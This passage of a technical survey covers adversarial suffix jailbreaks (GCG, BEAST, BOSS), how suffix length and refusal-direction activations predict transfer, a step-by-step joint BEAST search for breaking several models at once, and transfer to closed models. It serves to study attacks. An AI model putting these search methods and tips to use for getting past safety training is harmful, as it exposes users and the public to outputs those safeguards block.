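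- **The search made less progress.** On average, longer suffixes ended with a lower probability of "Sure", although they give the search more freedom. Andriushchenko and colleagues blame the irregular loss. The limit on iterations probably contributed too, since 1,000 iterations allow about 40 attempted changes per position in a 25-token suffix but only 17 in a 60-token one.
- **The model changed the subject.** With very long suffixes, the model often said "Sure" and then answered some unrelated request. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate, although they did not have the lowest probability of "Sure".

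The best suffix length depends on the method and the budget. *LARGO* (2025), which optimises a model's internal representations instead of swapping tokens, found that the attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300.

The best suffix length also depends on where the attacker will use the suffix. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used in the search, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found a similar pattern across requests. Lengthening a universal suffix from 20 tokens to 25 cut its success on new requests to 64%, and lengthening it to 30 cut it to 46%. Both papers suggest that longer suffixes overfit, meaning that the extra tokens exploit details of the model or requests used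 in the search.

Nearly every token in a longer suffix helps lower the loss. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a version of GCG that learns which suffix tokens matter least and removes them during the search, undoing any removal that raises the loss. On average it removed only 4% of the tokens at length 20 and 8% at length 30. This doesn't show that the remaining tokens help on other requests or models.

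### What predicts whether a suffix works elsewhere

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties of suffixes that work beyond the request they were made for. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model.

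Their analysis uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Let $\bar a_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$ be the average activations after harmful and harmless requests. The difference

$$d = \bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

is called the refusal direction, because earlier research found that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. If $a(r)$ is the activation after a request and $a(r,s)$ the activation after the request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

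$$a(r)\cdot d - a(r,s)\cdot d.$$

For example, suppose activations have two numbers and $d = (1, 0)$. If a suffix moves the activation from $(4, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, the push is 3 and the sideways movement is 2.

The push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the four models. Increasing it by one standard deviation, with the other factors at their averages, multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 20 to 40 on the other three. On Vicuna, the request mattered more than the push, and requests that already pointed strongly in the refusal direction were much harder to break. The sideways movement had smaller effects, helping on two models and hurting on two.

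Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model, so a suffix made for one request is not much more likely to work on a closely related request than on a distant one.

These results are more useful for describing successful suffixes than for finding them. Measuring the push requires the target model's activations, and anyone with that access could test the suffix directly. Unsurprisingly, a suffix that stops a refusal also moves the model away from its refusal direction. Ball and colleagues therefore added a reward for the push to GCG's loss and ran new searches on Llama 3.2. With the best of six weights, success over all combinations rose only slightly, from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two largest weights reduced it to about 1%.

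Transfer between models also depended on direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. *Breadth Beats Depth* reports a more extreme case, in which BOSS suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on 82% of requests to Yi-1.5-9B, but suffixes made on Yi succeeded on only 17% of requests to Llama 2. An attacker may therefore do better by searching on a resistant model, if the search succeeds there.

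Optimising a suffix to a very low loss may not help it work on other requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that GCG suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71% of other requests, compared with 46% for those with a lower loss. It suggests that long optimisation overfits a suffix to its original request, which would be another argument for short runs. However, the high-loss suffixes may come from harder requests, which could explain why they work better elsewhere. Suffixes from only ten GCG steps worked on 30% of other requests to Mistral-7B, but that model often complies without any suffix, so the search may have contributed little.

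### Joint BEAST: scoring each suffix on several models

Transfer rates show how often one model's suffixes work on another, but not how many suffixes an attacker would need to break a whole group of models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, define a measure of this. For a given request, let $C(s)$ be the set of models that suffix $s$ breaks in a group of $M$ models. Their systemic adversarial robustness is

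$$\frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\left\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{s\in V} C(s)\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M\right\},$$

the smallest number of suffixes that together break at least a share $1-\delta$ of the models, divided by the number of models. If one suffix breaks all four models in a group, the value is 1/4. If each model needs its own suffix, it is 1. The usual success rate with a separate search on each model would be 100% in both cases.

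The October 2026 paper estimates this number by searching for a suffix that breaks as many models as possible, removing those models and repeating the search on the rest. With a perfect search, breaking eight models this way would take at most $1+\ln 8 \approx 3.1$ times the minimum number of suffixes. A real search can miss good suffixes, and the paper notes that no general limit exists for that error.

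The search is a version of BEAST that works on all the remaining models at once.

1. AmpleGCG, the suffix generator, supplies ten suffixes of 20 tokens each.
2. For each suffix, every model proposes next tokens from its own predictions.
3. The program scores each extended suffix on every model and keeps the ten with the lowest average loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the suffixes have 30 tokens.

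Because the models split text into tokens differently, the program passes suffixes between them as text and measures their length with one tokenizer. It takes candidate tokens from each model at the point where the model's reply would begin, while the original BEAST draws them as continuations of the user's message.

Scoring each suffix on more models leaves less computation for width. One search has a budget of 15,000 queries for adding ten tokens. If scoring a suffix on one model counts as one query, the search can score 1,500 candidates per step with one model, but only 250 with six.

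Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used joint BEAST to study distillation, here meaning training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They compared two groups of open models before and after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and again after further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs. The table shows the average number of suffixes needed to break every model in the group.

| Group | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
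|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Fewer suffixes were needed after each round of training. The researchers conclude that models trained on the same teacher share more weaknesses, but the number could also have fallen because each model became easier to break on its own. If a suffix has an independent 50% chance of breaking each of six models, it breaks three on average. At 70%, it breaks more than four on average, so an attacker needs fewer suffixes even though the models share no particular weakness. The researchers also count a model as already broken if it answers the unmodified request.

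A third group, of ten smaller models, is a partial check. The number of suffixes needed to break 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by only 5%. These percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the models came to share weaknesses. Training each model on a different teacher would be a better control.

The paper also leaves some doubt about its set-up. It lists the original models in the six-model group as base models without safety training, and it gives the test set as 25 AdvBench requests in one place and 100 HarmBench requests in another.

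*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports the general idea with a different method. In all three pairs of models tested, as the student model learned from the teacher, its internal representations became more similar to the teacher's and jailbreaks transferred more often.

### How far this applies to the strongest closed models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026) took GCG suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. They succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of cases on other Qwen models, including one with 235 billion parameters. They succeeded in less than 2% of cases on three closed models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Universal suffixes reached 8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also closed.

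The task was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so suffixes that make a model answer a harmful request might transfer differently. But the result is consistent with Kov's earlier failure on GPT-4, and it covers newer models than most studies of transfer.

BOSS looks much stronger, with success rates of 57% on a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 81% on GPT-3.5. However, its prompt template places the optimised text before the request and includes an instruction on how to begin the answer. *Breadth Beats Depth* doesn't report how well this template works on its own, so we can't tell how much the search contributed to these rates. Plain GCG with the same template reached 45% and 43%.

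Results also vary greatly between closed models from one company. Andriushchenko and colleagues transferred suffixes from GPT-4 to several Claude models, allowing up to 100 tries. They succeeded on all requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The survey *SoK* (2026) found that their attack transferred best of those it compared, with an average success rate of about 43%. The attack includes a handwritten template, so its results are a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer on their own.

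None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026. The findings on width, length and joint search come mostly from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and joint BEAST can't include a closed model unless its developer reveals token probabilities. Low transfer rates don't show how well a model would withstand a direct search. In 2024, OpenAI's service still returned some of GPT-4o's token probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues used them to search directly on that model, which raised the success rate from 72% with a handwritten template to 100%.
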